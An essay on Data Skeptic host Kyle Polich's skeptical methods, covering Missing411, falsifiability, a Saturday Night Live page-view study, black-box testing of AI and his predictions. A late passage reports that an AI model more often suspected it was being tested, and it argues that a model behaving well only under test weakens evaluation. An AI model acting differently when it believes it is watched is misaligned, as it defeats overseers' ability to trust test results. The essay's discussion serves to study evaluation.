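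In February 2023, Polich discussed Missing411 again on Squaring the Strange, a podcast that examines paranormal and political claims. They discussed how Bigfoot and UFOs had become involved and whether Paulides had a coherent theory. Benjamin Radford, one of the hosts, had been the main speaker at the SkeptiCamp where Polich first presented the investigation. Radford was therefore well informed, but unlikely to challenge Polich as hard as a supporter of Paulides would have.

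In *Survey Design Working Session*, an episode from Data Skeptic's 2023 season on surveys, Gerbic and Polich reviewed some of the show's earlier surveys, drafted a new one about podcast listening habits and went through its results. A survey like this can also have a selection effect. If Polich recruited people through the podcast, the answers would overstate how much the general public listens to podcasts, however carefully he and Gerbic worded the questions.

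Polich was due to speak about cancer clusters at the January 2025 SkeptiCamp. The local journalist David Schmalz reported that Polich would discuss whether clusters in Southern California were coincidences or had a local cause. Chance can also produce apparent cancer clusters, but the data on cancer is much better than the data on missing hikers. California keeps a registry of cancer diagnoses, and the census records how many people of each age live in an area, so researchers can calculate how many cases to expect.

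## Judging claims about machine learning and AI

Polich wanted Missing411's supporters to make a claim specific enough to test, and he asks the same of people in his own field. In 2017, he told Software Engineering Daily that scientific work with data must start from a hypothesis that fits the data already available, makes predictions that someone can check, and is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show it to be wrong.

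According to Polich, data scientists rarely struggle with the first two requirements. Fitting the available data is usually trivial, and there are standard ways to check predictions, such as keeping some examples out of training and testing the model on them. Another method, k-fold cross-validation, divides the data into several parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. Polich considers the third requirement the most important, because a model can easily work on the cases its builder tried and fail on the ones that matter.

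Suppose a website trains a spam filter on a month of messages in which every spam message contained a link and no genuine message did. A filter that blocked every message with a link would score perfectly on both the training data and held-out messages from the same month. To find the flaw, someone would have to look for genuine messages with links and spam without them.

One mistake wouldn't show that the filter doesn't work, since nobody expects it to be perfect. The website would have to decide beforehand how many mistakes count as failure, for example blocking more than one genuine message in 1,000. Polich's list leaves out this step, and without it almost any result could be called a success.

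Polich dislikes hearing "we did it with machine learning and that's the end of the sentence". If someone promises to cure cancer with machine learning, you can learn very little from the method's name about whether it will work. The buyers in the failed acquisition had relied too much on the name. Polich can see why people accept such claims. Search engines were terrible until Google came along, and after a success like that it is easy to believe technology will solve everything.

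Polich has also praised a method without giving evidence. He told Teneva that his company was using the language model BERT and that its results were "nothing short of a miracle". He may have been right, but he didn't say what the task was or how well older methods did on it.

### The Saturday Night Live project

The project on musicians who appear on Saturday Night Live shows that even a light question can take a lot of work to test properly. In Data Skeptic's *Causal Impact*, released on December 2, 2016, Linh Da Tran suggested asking people what they thought of Kanye West before and after the show. Polich pointed out that people who answer a pollster's call aren't a random sample of the public, and that the first call might prompt them to look up the musician. Calling different people the second time would avoid that prompting, but the two groups might then differ for reasons unrelated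 to the show.

He and Karen Blakemore settled on Wikipedia page views instead, and hypothesized that an appearance would raise them. Polich preferred this measure to new Twitter followers, partly because looking somebody up takes more effort than a single click. He also considered Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have a reason to inflate it. Marketers try to inflate many online figures, but he knew of little incentive to do so with Wikipedia views.

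Polich and Blakemore used a music recommendation engine to choose similar artists for the related series that CausalImpact needs. They reasoned that interest in a genre helps every artist in it to some extent. The package combines those series with the earlier trend of the artist being studied. An analyst can also add prior knowledge, such as how much a television appearance usually helps.

In a made-up example, a performer's page normally gets 1,000 views a day, while the pages of several similar artists get 5,000 in total. On the day after the show, the similar artists get 5,500, so the model predicts about 1,100 for the performer. The page gets 9,000, so the estimated effect is 7,900 views. A week later, the model predicts 1,000, with a plausible range of 800 to 1,200, and the page gets 1,100. The extra 100 views could easily be chance.

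The real results looked much like this. Blakemore found that views rose for about one day and then returned to their earlier level. The spike falls on Sunday because Wikipedia counts days in Coordinated Universal Time, and it is already Sunday in that time zone when the show starts. When Polich said the following May that there "didn't seem to be much boost", he left out the spike. The hypothesis about page views held for only a day, and such a short rise in interest isn't much of a career boost.

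Views for Kanye West and Sia fell back quickly, but Courtney Barnett, an artist Polich had never heard of, seemed to keep some of her increase. Polich thought her views might even have doubled, though the graph's scale made it hard to tell. A lasting gain would make sense for a less familiar performer, who has more new listeners to win. But this evidence comes from one artist's graph, judged by eye. A better test would divide a whole season's musical guests by how popular they were beforehand and compare the two groups.

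Page views are an imperfect measure of popularity partly because people look up performers they don't know, whether or not they end up liking them. Tran listened to two of Barnett's songs and said she would forget her, but a viewer with the same opinion could still have added a page view.

The choice of comparison artists is another weak point, as Polich acknowledged. An artist more like the performer should give a better prediction, but someone who enjoyed the performance is also more likely to look that artist up. That would make the prediction too high and the estimated effect too small. William Martin of University College London, a guest on the same episode, had a cleaner comparison group in his study of app updates. He used apps that had released no updates all year, although those apps may well differ from the rest in other ways.

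### Testing a black box

A large neural network is much harder to follow step by step than a page-view forecast, but in 2017 Polich argued for trusting one anyway. He warned that his argument might be a little controversial. He said people don't necessarily need to understand much of the theory behind deep learning to use it, because they can test a system as a black box, judging it by its outputs on chosen inputs.

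He described testing an image recognition system by covering or blurring random parts of an image and measuring how much worse the system does. This doesn't require looking at any of the network's millions of internal numbers. If covering a dog's head makes the system get the answer wrong and covering the grass changes nothing, the system is probably using the head. If the reverse happens, it may have learned that dogs appear on lawns.

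Polich applied the idea to a medical system on which lives depend. Its results in training and cross-validation look excellent, but nobody knows for sure whether it will work on new patients. Ideally, its users would know exactly how it reaches its answers. If that is too hard, Polich said, they should try to fool it, since its failures will show its limits. If they spend a lot of time trying to show that it doesn't work and can't, that is "good evidence that you can trust that system".

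This is a sensible argument, and it describes how people trust many things they don't understand, including most medicines. How much trust it justifies depends on the number and kind of tests. If a system makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a hospital that used it for 100,000 patients might see 100 errors. That limit applies only to patients like those in the test, so it could fail to hold for a new scanner or a different population. Deliberate attempts to break the system can find rare faults much faster than random testing can, but only faults that somebody thinks to look for.

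Polich didn't want black-box testing to replace research on interpretability, the study of how models reach their decisions. In the same answer, he said researchers shouldn't give up on it, and he later devoted a season of the podcast to it. The first episode of that season, *Interpretability*, came out in January 2020 and featured Christoph Molnar, who had written a book on the subject. In September 2025, Kunal Mukherjee of Virginia Tech came on to discuss explaining real estate recommendations. According to ivy.fm, the conversation covered how explanations for a model's developers differ from those for its users. A list of the network's most important connections might help an engineer find a bug, but it wouldn't tell a home buyer why a neighborhood was a good choice.

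The show's most direct challenge to the 2017 argument came from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Her June 2020 episode, *Black Boxes Are Not Required*, was about whether a useful model has to be a black box, according to Data Skeptic (2020). Polich had started from the case where the system is too hard to understand. But if a simple model would be just as accurate, a hospital has no good reason to use one it can't understand. It should try to build a simple model before it spends months trying to break a complicated one.

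A more recent problem is that some AI models now detect signs that they might be in a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that this new model from the AI company Anthropic more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. The problem may extend beyond the few organizations with access to Mythos, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable, which is available to everyone but has stronger safeguards against misuse.

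This weakens Polich's argument considerably, because passing a test is good evidence only if a bad system would probably have failed it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is safe, and that a safe system would always pass. If an unsafe system would pass only 1% of the time, a pass should raise the tester's confidence to 99%. But if an unsafe system often recognized the tests and behaved well during them, it might pass half the time, and a pass would then raise the tester's confidence to only 67%.

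Polich compared a large model to another human being, whose motives people can't fully know but can test by experiment. The comparison fits well, because a driving test shows whether someone can drive safely but not whether they will speed when nobody is watching. Black-box testing is likewise good evidence of what a system can do, such as reading a scan correctly, at least if it is trying, but much weaker evidence of what it will do when it thinks the test is over.

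A model might say it suspects a test and still act exactly as it would anywhere else. But a tester can't establish that just by running more tests that the model recognizes. More realistic tests and monitoring the system in use would help. Interpretability research could also help if it let researchers check whether a suspicion was affecting the model's decisions. That makes this research more important than it seemed in 2017, when the main worry was that a system would make honest mistakes.

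### Three predictions

In the same 2017 interview, Polich predicted that chatbots would be "the new user interface" in five to ten years (2022 to 2027). He called this perhaps his bolder claim. He said developers could already put a simple bot on a website or in a messaging app in about an hour, and could cheaply rent services that analyzed language. He expected businesses to build bots for their own narrow tasks. For example, he imagined that 80% of visitors to a bank's website just wanted to know their balance or something equally simple.

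He was largely right. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, five and a half years after the interview, and chatbots became one of the main ways people use AI. But the ones that became popular were general-purpose systems, not the specialized bots Polich had described, and they do far more than look up balances. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its latest model had written a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

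If "the new user interface" meant that chatbots would replace other interfaces, the prediction looks worse. People still use menus, maps and charts, and in November 2026 Polich's own podcast covered ways to make charts accessible. The newest competitor may be the agent, a program that carries out a task by itself. IBM's 2025 panel discussion *ChatGPT study mode, shift from UX to AX* covered whether designing for agents was becoming the new form of user experience design.

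In the interview with Teneva, Polich also predicted that the term "data science" would become less popular as people described their jobs more specifically. He compared it to "computer programmer", which he said already sounded peculiar. The question was about the next five to ten years, and the interview probably took place in 2019, so the period runs from about 2024 to 2029.

The term "data scientist" was still in use in late 2025. Talk Python's *Building Data Science with Foundation LLM Models* (2025) introduced its guest, Hugo Bowne-Anderson, as a data scientist, although the episode was partly about a shift from analyst to "AI app builder". That shift fits Polich's idea that the work would split into specialties, but one podcast is weak evidence about a profession. A fair test would compare the share of job advertisements for "data scientist" with the share for narrower titles over time.

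The third prediction was that trading bots and financial advice bots would not disrupt finance. Polich said he was open to being wrong and admitted to being very cynical about the industry. If Apple found gold bars in a warehouse, he said, its share price would jump as soon as the news came out, so only the first traders to hear it would profit. A few large firms already compete for tiny advantages of this kind, and small ones can't afford to join in. For everyone else, Polich thinks, the market is more or less noise. He puts nearly all his investments in index funds and similar products, which follow the market instead of trying to beat it.

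This is a good argument against expecting a trading bot to make its owner rich. It is much weaker against advice bots, which don't have to predict anything. A bot could recommend a cheap index fund, as Polich might, and remind its user not to sell in a panic. If millions of people took that advice, human advisers could lose a lot of business even though nobody had beaten the market.

The prediction is also hard to check by Polich's own third requirement, because he didn't define disruption or give a deadline. Anthropic now advertises Fable 5.2's abilities in finance, but a model can be very good at analyzing companies without earning unusual returns, because other traders can buy the same model and prices will soon reflect whatever it finds.

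### General intelligence, scams and bots

Polich's views on the larger consequences of AI are harder to determine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The description of Data Skeptic's December 2023 episode *Q&A with Kyle* lists his thoughts on AGI as one of its four topics but doesn't summarize them.

Polich's guests disagreed with one another, so his choice of them doesn't settle the matter. The season listed in Data Skeptic's *Machine Intelligence* included Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, who wrote *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Koen Holtman appeared a month later in an episode titled *AGI Can Be Safe*. That December, in *Uncontrollable AI Risks*, Polich (2023) interviewed Darren McKee, a policy adviser who worried that AI might surpass human understanding and harm humanity. The interview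 is no evidence that Polich shared those worries.

In 2017, Polich told Software Engineering Daily that a person could have a good career helping one business after another with A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on different users. He said this would last for the foreseeable future, "until some AI figures out how to do that". He evidently thought AI could take over part of a data scientist's work, but he gave no date.

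In January 2024, he joined a discussion of AI on Squaring the Strange, in a week when AI imitations of George Carlin and Joe Biden were in the news. The topics included threats to writers and artists, scams, and how much of the reaction to AI was panic. Judging whether a fear is exaggerated requires a baseline for the actual danger, just as Missing411 requires a baseline. A skeptic would want to know, for example, how much money people lose to scams that use a cloned voice and how much they would have lost to an ordinary phone call.

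That August, Polich went on The Conspiracy Skeptic to discuss the Dead Internet Theory, the claim that bots now dominate online content. The episode's description on ivy.fm gives an extreme version, in which AI makes content for bots, with humans "out of the equation". Taken literally, that version is disproved by a single person reading a post. The claim that bots write most posts on a particular site is more plausible and still falsifiable, but testing it requires a reliable way to identify bots.

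Even a fairly good bot detector can mislead. Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the people. It would flag 125 accounts, and 45 of them would belong to people. Bots can also be numerous without having much influence. They could write most of a site's posts while its human users mostly read each other's.
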